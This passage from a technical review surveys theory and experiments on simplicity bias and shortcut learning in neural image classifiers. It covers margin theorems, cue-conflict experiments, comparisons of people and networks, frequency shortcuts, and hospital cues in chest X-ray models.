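f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ ReLU(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ).

Each output weight vⱼ stays at a random choice of 1/√k or −1/√k, and training changes only the input weights wᵢⱼ. These start very small, with a variance of 1/(dk log⁴ d). The number of coordinates must exceed a quantity of order √k log k, and the number of training examples must be at least of order d². Training uses large batches and hinge loss, which falls to zero once an example's margin reaches 1. After a constant number of steps, with high probability, the error on new examples is close to zero and every hidden unit j has weights of the following sizes:

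- linear coordinate: |w₁ⱼ| ≈ 2/√k
- three-slab coordinate: |w₂ⱼ| at most of order 1/(√(dk) log d)
- all noise coordinates together: at most of order 1/(√k log d)

The weight on the linear coordinate is therefore roughly √d times the weight on the slab coordinate, where d is the number of coordinates. With 10,000 coordinates, the ratio is about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. The slab weights barely move from their random starting values.

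This solution has a smaller margin than it could, where the margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest data point. Ignoring the noise, the nearest points of opposite classes lie at (1, 1) and (−1, 0), which are √5 apart. A boundary that used both coordinates could therefore stay √5/2, or about 1.12, from every point. The boundary that uses only the linear coordinate stays 1 away, which is a small loss. But Shah and colleagues state that their result also holds when the linear coordinate has a much smaller margin than the slab. If the linear coordinate's values were −0.1 and 0.1, the linear boundary would be only 0.1 from the data, while a boundary using both coordinates could be about 0.51 away. The loss grows with the number of slab coordinates, because a classifier that used them all could have a margin that increases with √d. When the margin is small, a slight change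 to the input can change the classifier's answer.

The theorem describes the network after a fixed number of steps and does not cover longer training. The paper's training experiments test whether the reliance persists in larger networks and on images.

### Why ReLU units favour available features

In the slab theorem, both coordinates predict the label perfectly. Hermann and colleagues asked what happens when a more available feature competes with a more predictive one. Their data contain two features, each with a scale a and a class separation μ. The scale represents availability, since a larger scale gives a feature a bigger effect on the input. Predictivity depends on μ alone. A μ of 0.84 gives 80% predictivity, and a μ of 1.28 gives 90%.

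The analysis replaces the trained network with regression using a kernel, a function that measures how similarly the network treats two inputs. This approximates the network well when it is very wide. The researchers then change the scale of one feature at a time and calculate how much the pattern of the network's outputs changes. If the pattern is more sensitive to the feature with the larger scale, they count the network as biased towards availability.

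In a linear network the kernel supports only one pattern of output on these data. Rescaling a feature multiplies that pattern by a constant, and the sensitivity measure cancels the constant, so neither feature has an advantage. The kernel for ReLU units supports two patterns, one linear and one not. Rescaling a feature changes the mixture of the two, and the difference between the sensitivities to features 1 and 2 has the same sign as

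a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂².

The network is therefore more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of scale and class separation. It is more sensitive to a shortcut with 80% predictivity than to a core feature with 90% when the shortcut's scale is more than about 1.5 times as large (1.28 ÷ 0.84). When the features are equally predictive, the network is always more sensitive to the more available one.

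This formula is clear, but it depends on several approximations. The network is fully connected with two layers, a quadratic approximates the exact ReLU kernel, and each class varies very little around its average. The last assumption fits awkwardly with the interpretation, because with so little variation either feature would separate the classes almost perfectly. The sensitivities to the two features are also identical in the first eight derivatives and differ only in the ninth. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the bias, but its size has to be measured in experiments. The paper's description of shortcut bias as "an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures" goes well beyond the case it analyses.

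### Dependence on a low-dimensional projection

The theorems so far apply to data whose features the researchers chose. Morwani and colleagues wanted a definition for any dataset, so they defined simplicity bias as dependence on a low-dimensional projection of the input. A projection keeps some directions in the space of inputs and discards the rest. The average greenness of a picture, for example, uses every pixel but only one direction, because it is a weighted sum of the pixel values.

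Their definition has three conditions. First, the projection must keep far fewer dimensions than the input has. Second, combining the kept part of image A with the discarded part of image B must give a network output close to the output for A. Third, a separate network trained only on the discarded part must reach high accuracy. Without the third condition, a network could count as biased for ignoring directions that contain no useful information.

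Their main theorem covers data in which the features are independent of one another within each class. Exactly one feature, the linear one, separates the classes with a single threshold, and at least one other separates them perfectly with a more complex boundary. The network has one infinitely wide hidden layer of ReLU units and trains in the rich regime, where its weights move enough to learn features from the data. If training on cross-entropy loss converges and certain technical conditions hold, the final network depends only on the linear feature, however many complex ones there are. The slab dataset that Shah and colleagues used is a narrow case of such data.

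The proof relies on Chizat and Bach's earlier result that such networks converge to a maximum-margin classifier. This is compatible with the finding that networks sacrifice margin, because "margin" means something different in each result. Chizat and Bach's margin is the lowest score that any training example receives in favour of its correct class, given a fixed limit on the size of the weights. The margin that networks sacrifice is a distance in input space. Pezeshki and colleagues likewise observe that a network can maximise the margin in its hidden representation while leaving a small one in input space.

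Morwani and colleagues also prove a version of this result for the lazy regime, but only for one dataset, in which the linear feature's range is at least seven times that of the others. That feature is therefore simpler and also much more available, as Hermann and colleagues define availability. For the lazy regime, they prove only that the predicted label stays the same when the other features change, whereas in the rich regime the whole output stays the same.

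The researchers tested the definition on photographs by using a ResNet-50, a convolutional network already trained on a large image collection, to turn each picture into 2,048 numbers, then training a network with one hidden layer on those numbers. On Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background partly predicts the type of bird, rich-regime training produced a network that depended mainly on three dimensions. Its accuracy was 91.9%, and fell only to 91.5% when the researchers replaced everything outside those dimensions with values from another image. This is good evidence that the network used little of the available information. But the ResNet could encode a bird's shape as a single direction in its representation, so a network that depends on few dimensions need not depend on a simple visual feature such as colour.

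### Learning in stages

Recent theory has concentrated on the order of learning. In some networks, the loss stays almost level for a long time, drops suddenly, and then levels off again. A common explanation is that training passes near a series of saddle points, where the gradient is zero but at least one direction still leads downhill. Gradient descent slows down near each saddle point, then eventually follows a downhill direction towards the next. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) offers a common account for fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks.

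The theory starts from the result that a large network contains the solutions of smaller ones. If two hidden units have identical weights, they receive identical gradients, so they remain identical and act as a single unit. A network with hundreds of units can therefore behave for a while like a network with one. The smaller network's best solutions are usually saddle points for the larger one, which can still improve by making its units differ. In this theory, a solution is simpler when it has fewer effectively distinct units. These units are neurons in a fully connected layer, filters in a convolutional layer and attention heads in a transformer.

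For a two-layer linear network, the theory also explains the order in which features are learned. When the weights start near a small value ε, they grow along each direction k as ε × e^(sₖt), where t is training time and sₖ measures how strongly that direction of the input correlates with the correct output. Suppose ε is 0.001 and two directions have strengths of 2 and 1. When the weights along the stronger direction reach 1, those along the weaker one are only about 0.03. The network's output barely depends on the weaker direction at this point, and the loss levels off until that direction grows too. Availability and predictivity both affect the order, because a larger input and a closer relationship with the label both raise sₖ.

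This mechanism does not apply to all networks. In a simplified form of attention, Zhang and colleagues attribute the stages to differences between the units' random starting weights rather than to the data. With other starting weights, the same architecture can learn smoothly, without stages. Their results about solutions inside larger networks apply broadly, but they study the movement from one saddle to the next in detail only for certain two-layer networks, and partly with heuristic arguments.

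Theory for deeper networks so far covers the first stage of training. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) studies how a deep ReLU network with very small starting weights leaves the saddle at zero. Along the fastest escape route, the later layers pass on approximately one pattern each, while the earliest layers may pass on several. The strongest pattern in layer ℓ exceeds any other by a factor of at least about ℓ^(1/4), which is 2 at layer 16 and 3 at layer 81, ignoring constants. The researchers conjecture that later stages add patterns one after another, but *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes saddle-to-saddle learning throughout training in deeper networks as an open problem.

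Learning simple features first can also help a network learn complex ones. Abbe and colleagues (2023), in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, measure the difficulty of a rule by its "leap", roughly the largest number of new inputs that a network must discover at once. The rule x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3, because no single input reveals anything about the answer. The rule x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because each term adds only one new input. With d inputs, they conjecture that training time grows roughly as d raised to the leap or to 2, whichever is larger. With 1,000 inputs, the first rule would therefore take about a thousand times as long to learn as the second. They prove a version of this for some functions and two-layer networks. Simple features thus help a network learn complex ones when both are part of the same rule, but hinder it when either would be enough to predict the label.

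### Learned first or used exclusively

That a network learns a feature first does not establish that it ends up using only that feature. The results support different claims:

| Result | Order of learning | Use at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bias with squared error | Slowly varying parts first | All parts, given enough time |
| Pezeshki and colleagues | Not stated in the theorem | Weaker response to the weaker feature |
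| Shah and colleagues | Linear feature within a fixed number of steps | Almost exclusive use at that point |
| Hermann and colleagues | None | Greater sensitivity to the available feature |
| Morwani and colleagues | None | Exclusive use in the rich regime, if training converges |
| Zhang and colleagues | Solutions with few effective units first | More units as the task requires |

If a network lacks a feature only because it learns the feature slowly, longer training should eventually supply it. Under Morwani and colleagues' theorem, longer training would not help, because training approaches a solution that does not use the complex features. The network would need a different loss, different data or a different starting point.

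### From these networks to working classifiers

The theorems that establish exclusive use all concern networks with a single hidden layer. Morwani and colleagues say they stopped there because nobody understands the training of deeper networks well enough to extend the proof. They add that this case matters in practice because developers often train only a small network on top of a large pretrained one. That defence is reasonable, but the linear feature is then linear in the pretrained network's representation, and it may be a complicated property of the image that pretraining has made easy to extract.

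*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves a simplicity bias without assuming that a straight boundary can separate the classes. The proof still assumes two layers and small starting weights, and it does not show which features the network learns.

Much of the theory also assumes that training steps are infinitely small. Real training takes finite steps on random batches of images, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* argues that such steps can erase some of the structure a network inherits from its starting weights. Simplicity bias also depends on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) examines Muon, an optimiser that makes updates of similar size in all independent directions of a weight matrix. Ordinary gradient descent learns the components of a task one after another, whereas an idealised version of Muon learns them together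 and so loses this form of simplicity bias.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found that networks learned simpler mappings faster in most settings, including when fully connected networks were trained on images. The relationship reversed when a ResNet was trained on images with Adam, a widely used optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter, although it held under stochastic gradient descent. The paper leaves the cause to future work. A ResNet trained with Adam is closer to a working image classifier than any network in the theorems, so the order of learning the theorems predict needs checking for each architecture and optimiser.

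## Experiments with cues planted in the training images

To find out which features a trained network uses, researchers build training sets in which they know, as far as possible, every feature that predicts the label. They plant two or more cues, such as a colour and a shape, and make each one agree with the label all or most of the time. After training, they break the link between one cue and the label in the test images and leave the other cues unchanged. If accuracy falls to chance, the network depended on the broken cue, and if accuracy stays the same, the network did not need it.

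A researcher can break a cue by randomising it, so it carries no information about the label, or by setting it against another cue, so that, for example, the colour indicates one class and the shape another. A conflict between cues shows which one determines the network's answer, but not whether the losing cue also has some influence. Randomising the cues one at a time measures the influence of each separately.

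### Digits joined to vehicles

Shah and colleagues joined pictures from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each image in one class pairs a handwritten 0 with a small colour photograph of a car, and each image in the other pairs a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. A network can therefore separate the classes by learning the digits, the vehicles or both. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

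The researchers used randomised accuracy to measure which features a network relies on. To randomise the digits, they replaced the digit in each test image with one drawn at random from either class, and kept the vehicle and the label unchanged. A network that uses only the digits will then be right about half the time, while randomising the vehicles instead should not change its accuracy. If both results occur, the network relies only on the digits.

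A cue can have a weak influence on a network's scores without affecting its accuracy. Suppose the score for an image is the sum of 8 from the digit and 1 from the vehicle, and any positive score means "truck class". Swapping the truck for a car lowers the score from 9 to 7, but the network still answers "truck class". The researchers therefore also calculated randomised AUC, which summarises how well the scores separate the classes across all thresholds, from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation. AUC would also stay at 1 in this example if the classes' scores were far apart, so the most sensitive test is to compare the scores themselves, which the researchers also did.

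Four convolutional networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) reached 100% accuracy on the images that joined a digit to a vehicle. Randomising the digits removed all relation between the networks' scores and the class, while randomising the vehicles hardly changed the distribution of scores. The networks had ignored the vehicles, although a GoogLeNet trained on the vehicle halves alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

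Ignoring the vehicles does not reduce accuracy on images like those in the training set, because the digit alone identifies the class. But when the digit is damaged, the network has no other cue to use. Its confidence is also misleading, because it is about as high for a zero joined to a truck as for a zero joined to a car, even though the truck indicates a different class.

Shah and colleagues tested whether networks would still rely on a simple cue when more complex cues predicted the label better. They used artificial data in which each example is 50 numbers instead of an image. The first number is a noisy version of the linear coordinate in their theorem. For 90% of the examples, its sign gives the class. For the other 10%, it is close to zero and carries no information about the class, so a rule based on the sign is right for half of them and for 95% of examples overall. Each of the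 other 49 numbers predicts the label perfectly, but the classes alternate across seven bands of values, so a rule based on one of these numbers needs six thresholds.

Fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples, and about 50% when the researchers randomised the noisy number. When the training data did not include the noisy number, they learned the banded numbers and reached 100%. Including it lowered their accuracy by about five percentage points, and a search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not restore the accuracy. The networks scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on their training examples, so they had fitted most of the examples where the noisy number indicated the wrong class, but without learning a rule that worked on new ones. Gradient starvation would produce this pattern.

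The researchers also connected simplicity bias to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image designed to make a classifier err. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that works on almost any image. For a DenseNet-121 trained on the joined images, 99.3% of the pattern's magnitude was on the digits. In two of the artificial datasets, 99.6% and 99.9% was on the simplest coordinate. This follows almost directly from the networks ignoring the other cues, since changing pixels that don't affect the output cannot cause an error. More interestingly, essentially the same pattern fooled fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, because all of them had learned the same cue. Perturbations of ordinary photo classifiers also tend to transfer between networks. A shared simplicity bias is a possible reason, but these experiments don't test it on photographs.

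### The objection that the datasets are toys

In the published NeurIPS reviews of Shah and colleagues' paper, one reviewer objected that anyone can construct a dataset on which a learner that prefers simplicity will fail, so the failures mean little unless the dataset resembles real ones. This reviewer thought the joined images of digits and vehicles might be more realistic, but did not think they could support the paper's claims on their own. Another reviewer liked the joined images best but considered most of the settings toy models. This reviewer also thought it too strong to say that simplicity bias "explains" adversarial examples and failures under changed conditions.

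Both objections limit how far the results extend. Even the joined images are unlike photographs, in which features overlap and few simple features predict the label perfectly. But the networks had enough capacity and examples to learn the complex cues, and did learn them when the simple cue was missing. So a large network will not necessarily use every predictive feature it can learn.

### Cues that predict the label equally well

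A digit and a vehicle differ in many ways, which makes it hard to say why one displaces the other. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used simpler images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They measured the decodability of each feature by freezing a network and training a linear classifier to identify the feature from one layer's activity. The test also works on an untrained network, because random filters still pass on much of the information in an image.

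In untrained copies of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and of ResNet-50, colour was the most decodable feature, followed by shape and then texture. The order was the same after networks were trained on images in which two features always occurred together, so that either one identified the class. The less decodable feature in a pair sometimes became harder to decode than it had been in the untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

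A feature that only partly agreed with the label did little better than an irrelevant one. When another feature predicted the label perfectly, training suppressed the partly predictive feature by roughly the same amount whether the agreement was weak or fairly strong. The feature became slightly more decodable than before training only at about 90% agreement.

These measurements show what a network represents, which may differ from what it uses, because a linear classifier can pick up information that has no effect on the network's answers. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tested the answers directly. It adapted the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a psychologist observes which rule a person uses to sort cards. Suppose all training images in class 1 show small red squares, those in class 2 show medium green ellipses, and those in class 3 show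 large blue triangles. After training, the researcher shows the network a small green triangle. The answer "1" means the network used size, "2" means colour, and "3" means shape.

The researchers averaged over all such combinations to get an accuracy for each cue. With three classes, a network that follows colour alone scores 100% when colour defines the correct answer. It scores 33.3% when any other cue defines it, because that cue agrees with colour in a third of the combinations.

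Researchers trained a fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer, ten times each, on simple drawings that varied in colour, scale, shape and orientation. All three relied almost exclusively on colour, though the ResNet-20 did so the least and also used scale, shape and orientation to some extent, in that order. When colour no longer predicted the label, the networks used scale instead. The order of preference was similar across such different architectures, so it probably depends largely on the cues themselves.

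When ethnicity, gender and age predicted the label equally well in photographs of faces, the networks favoured ethnicity, then gender, then age. But these preferences were much weaker, and none of the three attributes could explain the networks' perfect accuracy on ordinary test images, which suggests that the networks also used an unlabelled feature. Scimeca and colleagues concluded that networks are biased towards skin colour, but their experiment does not establish this because it did not separate skin colour from other facial features that differ between ethnic groups.

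### How much of the parameter space each cue occupies

Scimeca and colleagues explained the order of preference by applying the counting argument of Valle Pérez and colleagues to cues. They estimated each cue's complexity by looking for the ResNet-20 with the fewest parameters that could learn to label the drawings by that cue with less than 1% training error. This took 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for scale and 17,600 for shape. Even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This ranking matches the networks' order of preference.

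Scimeca and colleagues then tested how far a network could be moved from a solution that uses one cue before training led it to another. A reviewer of Shah and colleagues' paper had proposed a very similar experiment, starting from a solution that uses the complex cue. Scimeca and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on images whose labels depended on a single cue, such as orientation, shifted its parameters by a chosen distance, and retrained it on images in which all the cues agreed. Networks that started from a colour solution returned to colour even after a large shift. Those that started from other solutions ended up using colour more often as the shift grew. Colour solutions tolerated the largest shifts, followed by shape, scale and orientation. This nearly matches the order of preference, except that the ResNet-20 had favoured scale over shape.

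In another test, they constructed a continuous path from a colour solution to an orientation solution, along which the network still classified the training images almost perfectly. The network used colour for most of the path and switched to orientation only near the end. Both results suggest that colour solutions are more abundant. But the researchers examined only the neighbourhoods of a few solutions and the curves between them in a very high-dimensional space, so they did not measure the share of that space each kind of solution occupies.

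### A more available cue against a more predictive one

Experiments with equally predictive cues show which cue a network prefers, but not how strongly. Hermann and Lampinen tested the strength of the preference with strings of 32 binary digits. The first 16 digits contained an easy cue, which a linear rule could extract. The other 16 contained a hard cue, which depended on a combination of digits and had no linear relationship with the label. They kept the hard cue's predictivity at 90% and varied the easy cue's. A five-layer network relied on the hard cue when the easy one had low predictivity, but when the easy cue reached 80%, the network already relied on it more. However, the training set had only 256 examples, and under Marty and colleagues' compression account, even an ideal learner might favour the simpler rule with so little data.

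Hermann and colleagues studied the trade-off more precisely by controlling availability as well as predictivity. Each example in their main experiments starts with two hidden values, one for the shortcut and one for the core feature. They multiply each value by a scale, spread it along a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and add the results. The network receives only the resulting 100 numbers. The scale sets a feature's availability, as in their theory.

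To measure reliance after training, they gave the network 900 probes that covered a grid of 30 shortcut values by 30 core values, and calculated

reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σᵢ ŷᵢ sign(sᵢ)| − |Σᵢ ŷᵢ sign(cᵢ)| ).

Here n is the number of probes, sᵢ and cᵢ are the shortcut and core values of probe i, and ŷᵢ is 1 if the network assigns the probe to the positive class and 0 otherwise. A network that follows only the shortcut assigns the 450 probes with a positive shortcut value to the positive class, so the first sum is 450. Half of those probes have a positive core value and half a negative one, so the second sum is 0 and reliance is 2/900 × 450 = 1. A network that follows only the core feature has a reliance of −1, and one that uses both equally has a reliance of 0.

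Some reliance on a shortcut can be correct, because a weaker predictor may still add information. The researchers therefore subtracted the reliance of a statistically optimal classifier:

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier.

If a network's reliance is 0.2 and the optimal classifier's is −0.3, the shortcut bias is 0.5. This network gives the shortcut only slightly more weight than the core feature, but far more than the optimal classifier does.

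When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the one with the larger scale. With a large enough difference in scale, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. In one test, the shortcut had 64 times the scale of the core feature but a predictivity of 85%, compared with 90% for the core feature, and the bias towards the shortcut rose as the researchers added layers. Non-linear units also increased the bias, as the theory predicts, while linear networks were relatively unbiased. The researchers also made a feature less available by passing it through random non-linear layers before it reached the network, which then had to undo the transformation. This increased the bias towards the other feature.

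If a cue has the same value at every pixel it covers, its scale grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so a scale ratio of 64 would require one cue to cover 4,096 times as many pixels as the other. Much smaller differences mattered in an experiment with images, each containing a circle and a square whose colours represented the shortcut and the core feature. When the two colours predicted the label equally well, a ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as the circle's area grew. When the circle covered four times the area of the square, the network was biased towards the circle even if its colour predicted the label less well. One likely reason is that a ResNet averages its features over all positions before the final layer, so a larger object contributes more to the average.

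Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, so Hermann and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on the Waterbirds dataset. They fixed the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on test images where bird and background agreed and fell sharply where they disagreed. An optimal classifier's accuracy would have changed far less. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's color all raised accuracy on images where bird and background disagreed. Because these changes did not alter the correlation between bird and background, they are good evidence that a cue's availability affects how much the network relies on it, even in images close to real photographs.

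However, the calculation of how much the network should rely on the background assumes that it could recognise every bird perfectly, so the result may be too low. The same experiment on photographs of faces is harder to interpret. The core feature was whether someone had labelled the face "attractive", and the unwanted cue was a smile. A smile may have influenced the labellers, in which case it is not clearly a shortcut.

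### People and networks learning the same categories

The experiments so far compare networks with a statistical optimum, which may not describe how people learn. Networks can learn cues that people would overlook. In *Adding biological constraints to CNNs makes image classification more human-like and robust*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2019) found that convolutional networks tended to learn fine-grained patterns planted in the training images when the patterns predicted the class. In *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) showed that the predictive cue can be as small as a single pixel.

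Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, taught people and networks the same five new categories, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Each image showed a figure made of 30 to 55 coloured patches in five straight segments, and the segments were arranged into a different shape for each category. Each category also had a cue unrelated to shape. Depending on the experiment, this was one patch of a particular colour at a particular location, one segment of a particular colour, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure.

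Twenty-five people took part in each experiment. They saw 300 training images for one second each, and learned after each answer whether it was correct. The main network was a ResNet-50 pretrained to classify photographs from the large ImageNet collection. The researchers trained it further on 2,000 of the new images. In the test images they kept both cues, made them conflict, or removed one.

In the training images, shape and the other cue each predicted the category perfectly. In the experiments with patch location, segment colour and patch size, people relied on shape. When the researchers scattered the segments, so that only the other cue remained, people's accuracy was between 20% and 24%, no better than guessing. The ResNet-50 learned something about shape in these experiments, but it was more accurate with the other cue and followed that cue when the two conflicted.

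In a second version, 20% of the training images had scattered segments and thus no shape to learn, while the other cue was present in every image. A person who used shape and guessed on the remaining images would get about 84% right (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). People still relied on shape and remained at chance without it, though the other cue would have given them 100%. The exception was overall colour, where some people relied on colour and others on shape, but hardly anyone used both. The network switched almost entirely to the more predictive cue.

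The researchers then removed shape from the training images altogether, with ten people learning each cue.

| Cue other than shape | People's choice, shape in all images | People's choice, shape in 80% of images | People's accuracy with no shape to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of one patch | Shape | Shape | 17% |
| Colour of one segment | Shape | Shape | 21% |
| Average patch size | Shape | Shape | 52% |
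| Colour of whole figure | 12 shape, 13 colour | 7 shape, 18 colour | 99% |

The ResNet-50 learned all four cues with high accuracy. People failed to learn the patch and segment cues even though they could see them. In a pilot test, they could point to a patch's location to within about a quarter of its width. New participants still performed at chance on these two cues when the researchers told them what to look for, gave them three seconds per image and offered more money, so discovering the cue was not the only difficulty. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that memory is the limit. To learn which segment colour goes with which category, a person has to remember the five colours in each image and compare them with those in earlier images.

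The researchers repeated the experiments with a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet pictures redrawn in other styles, a method that encourages networks to use shape. This network used shape more, but unlike people, it still favoured the other cue when that cue was more predictive. The same happened when the researchers froze 49 of its 50 layers and trained only the last one.

The people in these experiments had a stronger simplicity bias than the network, if the test is whether a learner keeps to one cue when another predicts the label better. The network shifted towards the more predictive cue, as an unbiased learner might. However, it preferred the other cues when shape was equally predictive, which does indicate a bias, because a statistical model with no prior preferences learned both cues in parallel.

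The comparison is fair in the kinds of images and labels that people and networks received, but not in the amount of training. The network went through 2,000 images repeatedly until it made almost no errors on them, while people saw 300 images once and brought a lifetime of experience with objects that differ in shape. Malhotra and colleagues accept that some people might switch cues with much more practice. The results are therefore better evidence of what each learner does with a new task than of what it could eventually learn.

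### What makes a cue simple

The claim that networks use simple cues is circular if a cue counts as simple only because networks use it. To avoid this, researchers have to measure simplicity without letting the cues compete, and it must be possible for the measurement to be wrong about which cue networks will use.

The number of linear pieces in a decision boundary meets this requirement, but Shah and colleagues could count the pieces only for coordinates they had designed. For the joined images, they relied on the intuition that digits are simpler than vehicles, which a reviewer pointed out they had not justified. The intuition has some support, since the networks learned the digits perfectly but reached 95.4% accuracy on vehicles alone.

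Decodability before training also avoids the circularity. Hermann and Lampinen measured it on networks that had not yet learned any task, so its ranking of the features could have differed from that of the trained networks. It is also easy to measure on real images if the features are labelled. The parameter counts of Scimeca and colleagues avoid the circularity too, because they come from training on one cue at a time. However, both measures depend on the type of network used, so they describe what is simple for that type. They can predict which cue a network will rely on, but they do not explain why colour is easier to extract than orientation.

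The parameter-space estimates are weaker in this respect. To measure how far a colour solution extends, Scimeca and colleagues shifted the parameters of trained networks, retrained them on images in which the cues competed, and recorded which cue won. The result nearly restates the preference it is meant to explain, although it also shows that the preference persists from many starting points, including some near a solution that uses another cue.

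When an experimenter sets a feature's footprint, as Hermann and colleagues did with the circle and the square, its value doesn't depend on how the network behaves. Their general definition of availability does depend on the network's behaviour, because it covers whatever makes a network use a feature more than its predictivity would justify. They first inferred that the Waterbirds backgrounds were more available from the networks' excessive reliance on them, then tested this independently by reducing the backgrounds' area and colour.

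The measures also differ in which cues they can compare. Footprint cannot explain why networks chose colour over orientation in the drawings, because both are properties of the same object and cover the same pixels. It also fails to predict the result for the figures that Malhotra and colleagues used, where a ResNet-50 favoured the colour and location of one small patch over a shape that extended across the whole figure. A cue can cover very little of an image and still be easy for a network to extract. People found the same patch too hard to learn even when they knew what to look for, so a measure of simplicity that works for networks may not work for people.

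## Case studies of classifiers trained on real images

When nobody has planted a cue in the images, researchers have to infer which features a trained classifier uses. They usually alter part of an image and record how the classifier's output changes, or they test the classifier on images from a new source.

### Frequency shortcuts

A photograph is a sum of waves of different spatial frequencies. Low frequencies produce large areas of light and dark, and high frequencies produce sharp edges and fine texture. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues searched for "frequency shortcuts", small sets of frequencies that push a network towards a particular class.

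One study mainly used ImageNet-10, ten classes from ImageNet, and first compared the average strength of each frequency across the classes. Zebra photographs had unusually strong middle and high frequencies, while hummingbird photographs were weak at almost every frequency. A ResNet-18 learned these two classes faster than the others. In artificial images, too, the network first learned the class with the most distinctive frequencies, even when those were the highest frequencies. Networks therefore don't always learn broad outlines before fine detail.

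To find the frequencies a network uses for one class, the researchers removed one frequency from all the colour channels of that class's images and recorded how much the network's loss rose. They repeated this for every frequency, ranked the frequencies by the rise in loss, and selected the top 5%. Then they filtered every test image, whatever its class, to keep only those frequencies, and ran the network on the filtered images.

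Wang and colleagues looked for classes that the network still recognised after filtering and also wrongly assigned to filtered images of other classes. For example, if the network still recognises filtered images of zebras, the remaining frequencies are enough to identify a zebra. If it also labels filtered images of ships and frogs as zebras, it treats those frequencies as evidence of a zebra even when they come from something else.

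| Network and class | Class recognised, full images | Class recognised, 5% of frequencies | Other classes given this label, full images | Other classes given this label, 5% of frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, zebra | 96% | 80% | 0.2% | 11.8% |
| ResNet-18, container ship | 94% | 54% | 1.3% | 18.9% |
| ResNet-18, trailer truck | 96% | 6% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| VGG16, container ship | 96% | 70% | 1.3% | 42.0% |
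| ResNet-18 trained on restyled images, Siamese cat | 96% | 98% | 1.1% | 54.7% |

The ResNet-18 had a shortcut for zebras and container ships but not for trucks. The network in the last row was trained on images whose textures had been replaced to emphasise shape, and its shortcut for Siamese cats consisted of shape information. A frequency shortcut can therefore involve either texture or shape. A vision transformer recognised 92% of container ships from frequencies that the researchers had selected using a ResNet-18, but it also labelled 25% of the other images as container ships. Since such different architectures responded to the same frequencies, the shortcut probably depends largely on the dataset.

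The method has two weaknesses. First, filtered images do not resemble the training images, and a network may default to one class for unfamiliar images, which would also produce many false labels. Comparing the results with those for random sets of the same number of frequencies would test for this. Second, removing one frequency at a time can miss a feature carried by several frequencies, because the network can still extract it from the others.

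### Frequency shortcuts on altered test images

Wang and colleagues then built a test set of ten related classes, with 70 images per class in styles such as cartoon, sculpture and sketch. They replaced zebras with horses because horses have a similar shape but no stripes, and container ships with fishing vessels because the two have similar textures. The ResNet-18's average accuracy fell from 92% to 37%. It labelled only 3% of the horses as zebras, but 43% of the fishing vessels as container ships. The researchers concluded that a shortcut can hurt performance on new images when its feature is missing, and can give a false impression of good generalisation when the feature is present.

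The evidence for this is mixed. A network that correctly recognises zebras should not label a horse a zebra, so the result for horses is hard to count as a failure. Stripes arguably define the zebra class, which would make them a core feature. The result for fishing vessels fits the conclusion better, but the same network scored 61% on fire trucks, the counterpart of trailer trucks, a class for which the researchers had found no shortcut. Some classes may be easier to recognise in a drawing.

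A smaller test shows more directly that the network relied on stripes. The network labelled a picture of someone in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra with 99.8% confidence. When the researchers blended 40% of that picture with 60% of a picture of a horse, the network was still 97.3% confident that it showed a zebra. It labelled the horse picture alone as an ox. The test used only one pair of pictures, and the network had to choose among ten classes that did not include people or horses.

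### Hospitals as a cue for pneumonia

Some of the best-documented shortcuts come from medical images, because hospitals differ both in how they take images and in how ill their patients are. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays. Their 158,323 X-rays came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

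A network trained on combined X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The drop came largely from an inflated AUC on the mixed set, where the network could benefit from giving higher scores to X-rays from Mount Sinai. A rule that ranked patients only by hospital had an AUC of 0.861 on that set. When the two sources were tested separately, the network's AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays and 0.733 on the NIH X-rays, so it performed about as well in Indiana as it did within Mount Sinai.

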